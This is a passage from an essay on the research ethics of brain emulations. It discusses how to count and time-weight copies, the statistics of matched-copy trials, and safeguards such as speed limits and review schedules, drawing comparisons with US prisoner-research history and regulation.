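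The danger Emma might pose would justify testing her, and perhaps refusing to release her, but it is a weaker reason to train her not to examine her own values. The company might offer to compensate her for the harm with large amounts of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt this would happen in practice, and compare it to free-range meat, which most people don't buy because other meat is cheaper.

### Whether a change of character is itself a harm

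Suppose an edit makes an ambitious emulation easygoing. The edit causes no pain, and the emulation is as happy as before and can still plan, argue and refuse. On one view, the emulation has lost something because its character was part of who it was. On another, only wellbeing and agency (the capacity to form and act on one's own judgments) matter, so the edit did no harm unless it reduced one of them.

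The first view has some respectable support. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with slightly better ones. Few parents would swap their child for a slightly nicer one, and some people might feel the same about their own character. In the psychosurgery debate, the psychiatrist Peter Breggin called operations on the self a form of mutilation.

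People change a great deal in ordinary life, and they often want to. The philosopher Robert Neville answered critics of psychosurgery by saying that psychoanalysis affects people more profoundly, "at the heart of their character". If change were always a harm, then growing up, religious conversion and successful therapy would all be harms with compensating benefits, which seems a strange way to describe them. Most of what people fear in a changed character is more plausibly the loss of wellbeing or control.

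American courts have also tended to ask about control. In *Kaimowitz* (1973), a Michigan court considered a plan, approved by two committees, to operate on a confined patient's brain to reduce his aggression. The court ruled that he couldn't validly consent, partly because freedom of speech protects the freedom to generate ideas, and the operation might have impaired it. Three years later, in *Aden v. Younger*, a California court took freedom of thought to include access to treatment. A committee could leave a patient's thinking impaired by refusing an operation the patient wanted, so the state needed a strong reason to require committee approval. The court accepted that the state had such a reason for psychosurgery.

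The second view is weak because an edit can alter the person who judges the results. A copy that no longer cares about its marriage won't report the lost affection as a loss, and its wellbeing score may even rise. The characteristics each copy named beforehand help because they record what mattered to it before the edit. If the laboratory removes one without permission, it overrides the copy's own judgment and so harms its agency, even if the copy feels fine afterwards. Someone who thinks character matters in itself would also require permission, but for a different reason.

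The two views still conflict over a copy that agreed to the edit knowing it might lose its sense of humour, then lost it and doesn't mind. On the first view, the laboratory should record an injury and offer to reverse it, while on the second there is nothing to repair. A board could ask the laboratory to make the offer anyway, since the copy is free to decline.

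## Counting subjects who can be copied and run at high speed

After an ethics board estimates how badly the memory edit might harm one copy, it has to multiply that harm by the number of subjects. In a human trial that number is a headcount, but in the example study it could be 10, 200 or about 821, depending on what the board counts.

Review boards look at the number of subjects partly to limit how many people face a risk that nobody understands yet, and partly to judge the study's design. A study with too few subjects puts people at risk without answering its question, and one with too many puts more people at risk than it needs to. Volunteers may also want to know the number, and SUNO's *Basic Elements of Informed Consent*, a university checklist of what to tell them, includes it.

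| Unit | Example study | Useful for | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donors | 10 | Judging how far the results apply to other people | Extra copies of a donor add nothing to the count |
| Copies | 200 | Consent, withdrawal and care after the study | A copy that runs for a day counts as much as one that runs for four years |
| Subject-years | about 821 | Limiting total exposure | One copy for 821 years looks the same as 821 copies for one year |
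| Distinct streams of experience | 200 in practice, but possibly 20 | Avoiding double counting, if identical runs share one experience | Identical runs may not share one |

The count of 20 in the last row would require a very odd design, in which the laboratory gave all ten unedited copies of a donor exactly the same inputs and did the same for the ten copies with the same edit. Each group of ten would then stay identical, so the 200 copies would live only 20 different lives. In practice, one unscripted conversation would be enough to make them diverge.

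A board can use different units for different purposes, but it needs to decide whether identical runs count separately and whether a year experienced at high speed counts as a full year.

### Whether identical runs contain one experience or two

Suppose the laboratory doubts a result and reruns a copy's worst day with exactly the same inputs, so that the emulation goes through the same states and has the same thoughts. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. On that view, the rerun adds a second day of suffering. On the opposing view, Unification, identical brains share one experience, so the rerun adds no suffering.

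Bostrom's main argument against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so nobody could object to it on grounds of suffering. Torture would also be harmless whenever the victim's exact brain state already existed somewhere else. In an infinite universe, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever people did on Earth, so under Unification nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure.

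Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence in such a universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin, while a few observers with faulty instruments measure 3.1. People trust the 2.7 reading because such errors are rare. But if identical experiences count as one, each possible experience occurs only once, so mistaken readings are as common as accurate ones.

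These arguments are strong against a version of Unification that covers the whole universe. Someone could hold that only runs in the same laboratory merge, but it is hard to see why distance should matter.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. He imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping their matter piece by piece. He argued that you don't cross the table at any single swap, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where a person is. There are two working brains at every stage, and nothing in the story prevents each from having its own experience.

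Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, is more sympathetic to the view that identical copies count for less. He imagines a laboratory that scans Alice, a dying 21-year-old, and emulates her in a sealed virtual world. The laboratory could run the same life N times, or run N different people once each. "Replication futility" is the view that repeating Alice's life adds no value, and "replication inferiority" is the weaker view that it adds less than new people would. Kent suggests that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing arguably shouldn't matter. He doesn't claim to have settled the question, but he finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people.

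Kent's case is about creating good lives, while an ethics board worries mainly about bad experiences. Someone can think that the billionth happy Alice adds no value and still think it worse to torture her twice than once.

Kent also argues that if exact repeats add nothing, near-repeats, such as a life in which one pixel of the visual field is briefly a different shade, add almost nothing. A laboratory that used this argument to count a donor's twenty copies as little more than one subject would be overextending it, because four years of separate conversations make the copies differ by much more than a pixel. Kent warns that arguments from similarity could become a coded way of dehumanising groups of people.

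Engineers often run critical software on several machines and compare the results, so a laboratory could create exact duplicates of an emulation just to catch errors. With three machines, Duplication implies three times the experience. Bostrom's account of how one mind becomes two suggests a way to avoid this. He imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the wires changes nothing, but inserting insulation makes two computers, because each half could then respond to different inputs independently. Doubling single components whose outputs rejoin at once doesn't make a second mind, since one logic gate is far too simple to have experiences. A laboratory could therefore check for errors component by component without adding a subject, whereas using three machines that compared results once a day would probably add two.

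Bostrom thinks a system can produce a fraction of a mind, say 0.85, as when a program happens to run correctly on unreliable parts. No review board could measure that fraction, and it would do better to round up. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two independent runs of a program contain twice the experience of one. Adopting their view would hinder research very little, because an identical run produces no new data about the donor.

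### How much information the copies add

Copies that have drifted apart do produce new data, but much less than the same number of strangers would. If one copy of a donor has an excellent memory, the others probably do too. Let N be the number of copies, m the number per donor, and r the correlation between the scores of two copies of the same donor. If r is 0, they are no more alike than strangers, and if r is 1, their scores always match. The number of unrelated people who would give an equally precise average is

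effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 200 copies, 20 per donor and r = 0.9, the effective sample size is 200 / 18.1, or about 11 people. One copy of each donor would give 10. The other 190 copies add about as much as one more person, and even a million copies of each donor wouldn't bring the total to 12. A laboratory that reported a sample of 200 would seriously mislead its readers.

The same similarity makes copies excellent controls. Let d be the size of the edit's effect in standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power), with the usual 5 percent limit on false positives, the standard approximations are

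people per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

matched pairs = 2(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

To detect an effect of half a standard deviation, an ordinary trial needs 63 people in each group. The laboratory needs about seven pairs, each with one edited and one unedited copy of the same donor, if outcomes within pairs correlate at r = 0.9. Fourteen copies could then replace 126 people. This approximation slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small, and a more exact calculation gives nine pairs.

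| Correlation r | People's worth of information in 200 copies | Matched pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 32 |
| 0 | 200 | 63 |

Nobody knows what r would be. When the same person takes a good cognitive test twice, the two scores often correlate at 0.8 or 0.9, so 0.9 is plausible soon after start-up, but it is probably too high once the copies have spent four subjective years apart. At r = 0.5 the laboratory would need 32 pairs, which is still fewer subjects than an ordinary trial needs, but the reduction is no longer dramatic.

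The figure of 7 pairs also assumes that the edit affects everyone equally. Suppose instead that its effect averages half a standard deviation but varies between donors, also with a standard deviation of a half. The laboratory would need about 15 pairs, each from a different donor. If all the pairs came from one donor, it could measure the edit's effect on that donor precisely but would learn very little about its effect on anyone else. With only ten donors, three pairs from each would give roughly 80 percent power. Using ten pairs from each, as in the example study, would require 140 more copies and raise power only to about 86 percent.

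The formulas also require that pairs don't influence one another, so they wouldn't hold if the copies discussed their symptoms with each other. They can't detect a fault that the scanning method put into every emulation. If all ten scans lost the same slow chemical signal, more copies would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The laboratory would have to compare the emulations with biological people to find the fault.

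A board could reasonably start by offering the laboratory 20 copies, one pair per donor, or about 82 subject-years. The laboratory might answer that it wants to find smaller effects. With 100 pairs and r = 0.9, it could detect an effect of one-eighth of a standard deviation if the effect is the same in everyone. The laboratory would then have to explain why detecting such a small effect justifies another 739 subject-years.

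### Whether a fast year counts as a year

Counting in subject-years assumes that the time the copy experiences is what matters. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, the principle that when the length of an experience matters, its subjective length is what counts. They ask what a four-year prison sentence should mean for an emulation. At a thousand times normal speed, four calendar years would be four thousand years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would take about a day and a half of calendar time.

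In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen rejects the principle, at least for pain. He argues that no plausible theory of what it is for time to feel slow also explains why pain should be worse when time feels slow. On one theory, time seems to slow down in a car crash because the driver's thoughts speed up relative to outside events, but thinking faster during a pain doesn't by itself make the pain worse.

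Many people think emulations provide the best argument for measuring pleasure and pain by how long they feel rather than by clock time, but Mogensen rejects that argument. He imagines that somebody records a lifetime of Simone's brain activity and replays it twice, once in under an hour and once over decades. Both runs feel the same from the inside, so they seem to contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. He answers with a much simpler mind that has one constant pain and almost no memory. If the pain lasts two seconds, you can match each of its moments with an exactly similar moment of a one-second version. In that sense the two pains also feel the same, yet the longer one is clearly worse.

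Mogensen also rejects the argument that Simone's runs must be equal because they carry out the same computation. Abstract models of computation leave out time, and he thinks this is a gap in the models rather than a discovery about minds. A commenter on *Welfare and felt duration*, a forum post about the paper, thinks the argument does not need a controversial theory of computation, and describes two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one of them twice as fast.

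If Mogensen is right, the example study contains about 16 years of experience for the purpose of measuring pain (200 copies for 30 calendar days), not 821. A laboratory could then remove 98 percent of the badness of a painful test by running it 50 times faster, which is hard to accept because the copy would experience just as much time in which to ask for it to stop. It is also strange that, on a machine as slow as the one in the Fudan simulation, one experienced minute of pain would count as two hours.

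Evidence from animals gives some support to counting subjective time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published an estimate of about a 70 percent chance that species differ in their experience of time in ways that matter morally, though those differences are probably much smaller than a factor of 50. In any case, pain is only part of what the copies risk. Each would experience and remember 1,500 days away from its family, and Mogensen's argument doesn't show that this separation should count as only a month. A cautious board would count subjective or calendar time, whichever is longer.

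The effect of speed on supervision doesn't depend on this dispute.

| Calendar time | What happens | Time for a copy at 50 times speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | A technician responds to a request to stop | 8.3 hours |
| 64 hours | The office closes from Friday evening to Monday morning | 133 days |
| 30 days | The study runs from start to finish | 4.1 years |
| 1 year | The board carries out its annual review | 50 years |

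The example study would end eleven months before its first annual review. US rules allow a board to review it sooner. According to Cedar Crest College's *Continuing Review of Approved Research*, boards must review research at intervals suited to its degree of risk, and at least once a year. Guidance from the federal research-protection office, OHRP (2022), allows approval periods shorter than a year.

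Since January 2019, however, some studies have needed no continuing review, including those that have finished their interventions and are only analysing data. A laboratory could claim that the memory edit was its only intervention. Because US law would probably treat an emulation as information about its donor, the laboratory might describe the next four subjective years as data analysis.

### Limits on copies and speed

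A cap on total subject-years is the most direct limit on exposure, but it is easy to evade on its own. Under a cap of 82 subject-years, a laboratory could start about 30,000 copies and delete each one after a day. The board would also need to cap the number of copies started, counting crashed runs, restarts and surplus copies that the laboratory deletes. Because the laboratory could split one study into ten, both caps should cover all use of a donor's scan across studies and laboratories. A year of severe pain would still count the same as a year of memory tests, so painful procedures would need a much smaller cap of their own.

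Researchers already need approval before they change a protocol, as the University of Pittsburgh reminds its investigators, so adding copies partway through a study would require a new decision. Copies could easily be made faster than that decision. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a population of digital minds might double in minutes or hours, given enough hardware. At one doubling an hour, 20 copies become 640 in five hours. A technical lock would limit copying better than a promise would. For example, an outside body could hold the restore points and release only the approved number. Someone would still have to check for copies that the laboratory made from a running emulation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as an inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report any crime and then discard its memory of everything else, though it might need protections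 too.

Reviews could be scheduled by the copies' subjective time. For copies running at 50 times human speed, one review per subjective year would mean one every 7.3 calendar days. The laboratory should pause the copies for each review, because otherwise they would experience a two-hour meeting as more than four days and a week's wait for it as nearly a year. The interval should depend on how long the study has run, not on how old the copies are, because a laboratory could otherwise avoid review by restoring every copy to its first day after eleven subjective months.

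Human staff can't monitor a copy running at 50 times normal speed, so software would have to pause it at signs of severe distress. Checking once per subjective minute means checking every 1.2 seconds of real time. False alarms would be tolerable, because the copy experiences no time during a short pause. At one false alarm per 1,000 subjective days, 200 copies would produce about ten per calendar day. Distress could still go undetected if the laboratory sets the threshold for pausing too high, or if the edit suppresses the signs of distress without removing the distress. The board should fix the threshold in advance and have someone outside the laboratory test the software on edited copies.

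The laboratory should also start the copies in stages. In the 2006 London antibody trial, researchers dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, so they had dosed the last man before they could learn from the first man's reaction. The laboratory could run one pair of copies for 100 subjective days before editing any others, which would delay the study by only two calendar days.

A speed limit could follow from how quickly people can help. If W is the longest a copy should have to wait for a person, in subjective time, and D is how long the staff take to respond, in calendar time, then

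maximum speed = W / D

With a one-hour limit and a ten-minute response, a copy could run at up to six times normal speed while staff were on duty, and the laboratory would have to pause it overnight. With night staff, the laboratory could run the copies round the clock and complete the 1,500 subjective days in 250 calendar days. The computing cost would be about the same if it is proportional to speed. Copies that can pause themselves need this limit less, but a confused or panicking copy might not use the control.

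The speed limit has to apply to a copy's highest speed, because a laboratory that ran its copies at 50 times normal speed for one hour a day and paused them for the other 23 could truthfully report an average of about twice normal speed.

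## Emulations as a captive research population

An emulation can't leave the laboratory's computer, no matter how few copies an ethics board allows or how slowly they run. The United States has special rules for research on prisoners, who also can't leave. An emulation wouldn't count as a prisoner under those rules, although it would depend on the laboratory more than a prisoner depends on a prison.

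### Why prisoners got special rules

In the 1940s the US Army badly needed malaria drugs, and University of Chicago doctors tested them on inmates of Stateville prison in Illinois. Harcourt (2011) recounts in *Making Willing Bodies* that the first 432 subjects signed release forms and let ten infected mosquitoes bite each of them. Control subjects got no treatment until they had run a fever of at least 102°F (about 39°C) for five days straight. Newspapers reported no deaths, but Nathan Leopold, a convicted murderer who worked on the project as a technician, described a death in his memoir.

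The men had many reasons to volunteer, and 487 did so on the first day the prison asked. They got between 10 and 100 dollars, the hospital ward was more pleasant than the rock pile, and the parole board usually took two years off a volunteer's sentence. Leopold volunteered seven times before the doctors agreed to infect him. Prisoners were very convenient for the researchers, who followed up nearly 100 percent of them because nobody went home. One of the researchers, Ernest Beutler, later remarked that you couldn't do that with people who had jobs.

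Defence lawyers at the Nuremberg Doctors' Trial argued that experiments in American prisons were ethically no different from those in the camps. Andrew Ivy, the prosecution's medical expert, encouraged the governor of Illinois to appoint a committee on prison research and became its chairman. *Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners* (Harkness, 1996) reports that Ivy then testified on the committee's authority that the American research was ethically ideal, although the committee had never met. The lawyers' comparison was poor, since the men at Stateville prison in Illinois could refuse. But Ivy's testimony did not settle how far a prisoner's signature showed voluntary consent.

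Prison research grew after the war. At Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia, the dermatologist Albert Kligman tested products for drug and chemical companies on inmates until 1974. *Experimentation on Prisoners* (2009), a law review article, cites a history that calls the prison the birthplace of the acne drug Retin-A. By 1974, opinion had turned against prison research. *The Stateville penitentiary malaria experiments* (2013) describes how commentators first treated Stateville as a model of ethical research and later as a standard example of abuse.

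The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which later wrote the Belmont Report, visited four prisons and interviewed many inmates for its 1976 report, *Research Involving Prisoners*. Nearly all the prisoners taking part in research said they did so freely and wanted it to continue. The Commission still concluded that prisons lacked the conditions for a sufficiently voluntary choice.

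The Commission reached this conclusion by choosing between two readings of respect for persons. On one reading, respecting prisoners means letting them volunteer like anybody else. The Commission chose the other, which holds that when people regularly do things they would avoid if they were better off, respecting them means protecting them from whatever pushes them to do so. The Belmont Report repeats the point and calls it a dilemma. A review board would face the same dilemma with a copy, since it would insult the copy by ignoring its consent but might help the laboratory exploit it by simply accepting that consent.

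### Choosing subjects because they are available

The National Commission's main objection to prison research was that researchers were placing a burden on prisoners because of their "captive status and administrative availability". It was less concerned about danger, and thought the risks might be rather small compared with those of many jobs. The evidence complicates this objection, since the prisoners who took part were mostly white and better educated than other prisoners. If taking part was a privilege, the injustice was partly to those who missed out.

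Under Belmont's principle of justice, a review board should ask whether researchers chose a group because of the problem they are studying, or because its members are easy to reach, in a weak position or easy to manipulate. Research also shouldn't draw too heavily on groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results.

The laboratory in the example study has a good scientific reason to use emulations, because edited and unedited copies of the same donor make an excellent comparison. It also has practical reasons, similar to those for using prisoners at Stateville, because the copies never miss an appointment and can't leave for a better job. A board could separate the scientific reason from the practical ones by asking whether the laboratory would still use emulations if each copy could leave at will and charge a fee.

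Manipulability is harder to deal with. Belmont's test assumes that the feature that makes subjects useful differs from the one that makes them vulnerable, but the laboratory's ability to edit the copies' memories does both. The principle about benefits is easier to apply, and the study does badly on it. Knowledge about working memory would mostly help biological patients, and copies that the laboratory deletes on day 30 would get nothing from it.

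### Subpart C and the example study

The government turned much of the Commission's advice into Subpart C of 45 CFR 46 in 1978. When HHS (2024) last amended the subpart, it made no substantive changes. HHS's *Common Rule Subpart C* defines a prisoner as "any individual involuntarily confined or detained in a penal institution", including people awaiting trial. A laboratory isn't a penal institution, so the copies wouldn't count as prisoners even if the law accepted them as living individuals. If the laboratory scanned a donor in prison, the definition would cover the donor but still not the copies.

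If a board applied Subpart C anyway, it would have to make seven findings before approving the study.

| The board must find that | In the example study |
| --- | --- |
| The research is of a permitted kind | The memory edit is not |
| The advantages of taking part, compared with ordinary prison life, aren't large enough to impair a prisoner's judgment of the risks | This fails if a copy that refuses loses its running time |
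| The risks are similar to those that free volunteers would accept | Nobody can check this directly, because there are no free emulations |
| Selection is fair and free of arbitrary interference, with controls normally chosen at random | An outsider should draw lots among each donor's copies |
| Subjects can understand the information | This is easy before the edit and harder afterwards |
| Parole boards will ignore participation, and prisoners know this | Whoever decides how long a copy runs must ignore whether it took part |
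| Subjects will get any follow-up care they need, whatever the length of their sentences | The laboratory must pay for care after day 30 |

Subpart C permits only four main kinds of research, plus some epidemiology under a 2003 waiver. Researchers may study the causes and effects of imprisonment and crime, or prisons as institutions, if the risk is minimal and the subjects suffer no more than inconvenience. They may study conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis, after the health secretary has consulted experts. They may also test practices that are reasonably likely to improve the subject's own health or well-being.

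The memory edit fits none of these. Presenting the unedited half of the study as research on the effects of confinement would be hard to justify, because researchers who study imprisonment work with people whom a court has already locked up for other reasons. This laboratory would be creating 100 people and confining them for four years to see what happened, which is much more than an inconvenience. Research on repairing damage from the scan would fit much better, because it could help the copies that took part.

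Subpart C also requires that most of the board's members have no other connection with the prison, and that at least one be a prisoner or a prisoner representative with suitable experience. An emulation on the board would know things no other member could, such as what it is like to be paused. But one that ran on the laboratory's machines would depend on the laboratory for its existence, and the laboratory could keep restarting it at each vote until it voted as the laboratory wanted. An emulation hosted elsewhere would be a better choice. Until one exists, a former prisoner with a technical adviser might be adequate.

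A prisoner normally has a release date, a body that keeps working overnight without staff, and some access to courts. A copy may have none of these. The laboratory also decides what the copy sees and can change what it remembers, which gives it more control than a warden has by censoring mail. The copy could still be better off than many prisoners in some respects, since it needn't fear violence from other inmates and the laboratory could give it a pleasant home. Those comforts would make confinement more bearable but wouldn't make the copy's consent any freer, because the laboratory could remove them at any time.

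### Running time as an inducement

The Illinois parole board shortened the sentences of prisoners who volunteered for research. A laboratory could offer copies longer lives, which would be a much stronger inducement. A copy that expects to be shut down on day 30 might accept almost any edit in exchange for another decade.

The National Commission wanted prisoners to have access to adequate food, hygiene, medical care and income without joining a study. The equivalent minimum for a copy would be running time, repairs and contact with the people it knows. The laboratory should guarantee these before it mentions the edit, and provide them equally to copies that refuse it.

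Any payment beyond the minimum raises a problem that the Commission admitted was hard to solve. Generous pay can tempt prisoners to take risks, but low pay lets the sponsor profit from their captivity. One suggestion was that sponsors pay the outside rate, with each subject receiving only the normal prison wage and the difference going into a fund for all the prisoners. If a laboratory owed each volunteer 1,000 extra subjective days and shared them among all 200 copies, each volunteer would gain only five days from its own decision to take part. This would almost remove the temptation, and the laboratory would still save nothing by using captives.

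The Commission also mentioned holding the difference until the prisoner's release. This works for money because a freed prisoner can usually earn more elsewhere, so the sum matters less. It wouldn't work for running time, because a promise of ten years after the study would tempt a copy just as strongly as ten years during it.

### Risks that free volunteers would accept

Subpart C's comparison with free volunteers is a sensible check on a prisoner's consent. If nobody outside prison will take a risk for the same pay, the prisoners who accept it are probably doing so because they are prisoners. The National Commission suggested including non-prisoners in the same projects or in similar ones run in parallel.

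For emulations, a board would need a substitute. It could ask the donors whether they would accept the edit, but people are more willing to accept a procedure when it is hypothetical. It could also look for biological volunteers willing to accept a similar impairment. That test would be too strict for painless risks that a restore point makes less serious, and too lenient for others. A person who accepts four years of poor memory still has a home, a doctor and a legal identity, while the copy may lack all three.

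The best comparison would be with copies that have secure funding and could move to another host. The laboratory could create a few of these first and ask them about the edit before asking the dependent copies. They would need to know that they would lose nothing by refusing. If most of them refused and most of the dependent copies agreed, the board should suspect that the dependent copies agreed because of their dependence.

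### Chomanski's case for competing protectors

Chomanski doubts that any single authority could be trusted to protect emulations. He starts from Vrousalis's idea that you are vulnerable to anyone who alone can supply something you need and is free to refuse. You become less vulnerable if there are more suppliers, if you need the thing less, or if the supplier is less free to refuse. An emulation's need for running time fits this definition about as fully as possible. Small children are similarly dependent, but they grow up, and adults who depend on a pilot or a spouse have usually chosen to. An emulation might have an adult mind but remain as dependent as a child for its whole existence, and nobody can ask it beforehand whether it accepts this.

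Chomanski's story about Balthasar, who can have a child if he accepts a device that controls the child, also raises the question of whether the genie may make such an offer at all. Chomanski uses this to ask whether a society may set up a system that gives anyone so much power. In a perfectly just world, the genie wouldn't need to vet Balthasar or watch him. In a thoroughly cruel world, vetting would be useless because the inspectors would be cruel too. In the real world, most people are mainly self-interested, so the system has to give them an incentive to treat the child well. Chomanski thinks the same is true of scientists who create emulations. He rejects leaving them unregulated, but he also rejects a ban, which would give up the benefits and might create a black market.

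A central system would have to vet the creators of emulations, monitor them and punish abuse, and Chomanski sees problems with each task. Licences to make emulations would be valuable, so interested parties would try to control who got them. He cites several studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and emulations wouldn't have parents who loved them. He also finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect subjects. Voters could in theory overrule bad protectors, but most know little about policy and would have little reason to study this issue.

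The evidence on child protection is weaker than he suggests. Studies of investigated families can't easily show how many other parents behave better because they could be investigated. Still, he is right that it makes no sense to distrust the scientists but assume their regulators will be selfless.

Chomanski therefore proposes to protect emulations through competition. Emulations would use some of their earnings to pay protection agencies to watch over them, and the agencies would try to win customers from careless rivals. Alternatively, emulations could choose their citizenship, and states would compete to attract them as taxpayers. Emulations of animals couldn't sign contracts, so he would let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This could give plaintiffs a reason to look for abuse, or even to want it to happen, and he suggests that liability insurers might help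 control this incentive.

### Protection for a copy with no income

The copies in the example study earn nothing, and letting them work wouldn't help much. At the prices given earlier for running at five times normal speed, an emulation would have to earn 4,000 to 16,000 dollars per subjective hour, including while it slept, to pay for its computing before it could buy any protection.

If the laboratory paid the agencies instead, they would compete to please the laboratory. It would be better for the laboratory to put money in trust for each copy before the copy is first started. The copy could then choose and switch agencies, and the laboratory would have no say in where the money went. This would keep the competition that Chomanski wants, but a board or a law would have to force the laboratory to pay, so his decentralised solution would depend on a central one.

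Citizenship would do less for these copies, because a state that competes for taxpayers has no reason to want residents who cost thousands of dollars an hour. Moving would also be difficult. A restore point of 1 to 3 petabytes would take between 9 and 28 days to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The original would still be in the laboratory afterward, and it may have wanted to leave just as much as the copy that was sent.

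Lawsuits may work better for research copies than for the animal emulations Chomanski had in mind. A copy with no money needs someone else to pay for its case, but unlike an emulated dog, it can explain what happened. The plaintiff's lawyers would need a private way to talk to the copy, and a court would first have to accept that harming a copy is a legal wrong. At present, the most likely plaintiff is a living donor suing over privacy.

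### Owning the hardware

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and an agency can't protect a copy if the laboratory controls the machine. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, suggests giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies". He adds that encryption or tamper-resistant hardware might help.

If an emulation owned the computer it ran on, a laboratory would need its permission to edit it, much as a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate. But current law is unlikely to let an emulation own anything, so a trustee would have to hold the computer for it. If all 200 copies ran on one supercomputer, a share of the machine might be of little use to each copy, because the laboratory could still control the electricity and the maintenance staff.

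Encryption could make an unwanted edit technically difficult as well as illegal. If the copy or its trustee held the key, the laboratory couldn't read or usefully change the copy's memories without their help. But software that monitors the copy for distress might not be able to read its state either. Someone outside the laboratory could run that software, with permission only to pause the copy.

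Chomanski objects that ordinary, self-interested people would have to enforce these protections too. They would, but they would also have to enforce a contract with a protection agency. If someone outside the laboratory holds the key to the lock, the laboratory at least can't abuse a copy without somebody else's cooperation.

### Research that would help the copies

Strict rules can also harm captives by keeping them out of research they want or need. Harcourt mentions that 96 of the 175 inmates of a Pennsylvania county prison wrote to a newspaper in 1973 to protest the end of medical experiments there. When the Food and Drug Administration tried to adopt rules like Subpart C, prisoners who wanted to take part in research sued. According to the National Academies' *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007), the agency still had no equivalent rules, and the CIA and the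 Social Security Administration were the only agencies outside the health department that had adopted Subpart C.

An Institute of Medicine committee wrote that report in 2006. It recommended replacing the fixed list of permitted research with a judgment of each study's risks and benefits to prisoners, under much stronger supervision. It also wanted to cover people on probation and parole, because their liberty is restricted too. HHS hasn't adopted this approach. The committee's wider definition would still exclude emulations, because it depends on the criminal justice system, but its reasoning supports including anyone whose liberty is similarly restricted.

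The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki takes a similar position on vulnerable groups in general. Researchers must weigh the harm of excluding a group against the harm of including it. Research on a particularly vulnerable group must respond to its health needs, and the group must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should study a less vulnerable group instead if they can, unless excluding the vulnerable one would worsen its disadvantages.

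Early emulations would have many health needs. Suppose many copies woke with panic attacks because the scan had missed some slow chemical signal. Researchers could test a repair only on emulations, so a ban on research would leave all these copies with panic attacks. Helsinki would support a trial. Subpart C would allow one too, but if some copies went untreated as controls, the health secretary would first have to consult experts and publish a notice. If that took 60 calendar days, a copy running at 50 times normal speed would wait more than eight years, so the laboratory should pause any copy that preferred not to experience the delay.

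The memory edit can't be defended this way, because none of the copies needs it. Subpart C would forbid it. The National Commission had proposed allowing research like this under narrow conditions, but the government left that proposal out of Subpart C. Researchers would have needed an important purpose, compelling reasons to use prisoners and a fair distribution of the burden. The prison would also have had to be open to outsiders, with uncensored letters, private interviews and a grievance committee that included elected prisoners.

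A board could offer the laboratory the same terms. The scientific case for matched copies might count as compelling, at least for a mild edit that the laboratory could reverse. The laboratory would probably find openness harder to accept, because it would have to let 200 research subjects contact lawyers and journalists over a channel it could not read or switch off.

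## Who would review the research, and whether review works

A laboratory is unlikely to let its emulations contact lawyers and journalists privately unless someone can require it to. In most human research, an ethics board would be responsible for requiring this. But existing boards have no authority over most privately funded work on emulations, and there is surprisingly little evidence about how well they protect biological subjects.

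### What an ethics board can do

Under the Common Rule, a review board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. More than half of the members, including a non-scientist, must attend a vote. The board can invite outside experts, but they can't vote. A member with a conflicting interest may only answer the board's questions.

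The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. The institution's managers can block a study the board has approved, but can't approve one it has refused. Once a study is running, the board can send someone to watch it. The board can suspend or end approval if the researchers break the board's conditions or a subject suffers unexpected serious harm.

In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The review board had approved the study without learning of reports from the 1950s that the drug could damage the lungs. After her death, the federal research-protection office briefly suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on human subjects. That penalty would not deter a company that takes no federal money.

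### Whether a private company would need approval

If a company paid for the example study itself, tested no drug and sold no medical product, it would almost certainly not need an ethics board's approval to run and edit the copies in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. It would be more likely to need permission to scan the donors.

| | Scanning a dead donor | Scanning a living donor | Running and editing copies |
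| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A valid anatomical gift, but no federal board approval | Board approval if the scanner counts as an experimental medical device, or if a state law like Maryland's applies | No approval |
| European Union | Depends on the country | Depends on the country; France requires committee approval for medical research on people, whoever pays | No EU requirement |
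| United Kingdom | Consent and, in most of the country, a licensed site | Approval if the company recruits NHS patients or tests a medical device | No approval |

EU clinical trial rules require ethical review across the Union, but only for medicines, and a separate regulation covers medical devices. National laws on other medical research protect human beings, so a company could argue that these laws stop applying once the scan is finished.

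The UK's position is clearer because its law already has a gap for brain organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) explains that the Human Tissue Act excludes material created outside the body, even if it consists of living human cells. A law that excludes living brain tissue grown in a dish is very unlikely to cover a computer program. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics committees in England, says organoid research is within its remit if it involves "people or their tissue" (HRA, 2026). On that test, its remit would cover research on the donor's brain but not on the copies.

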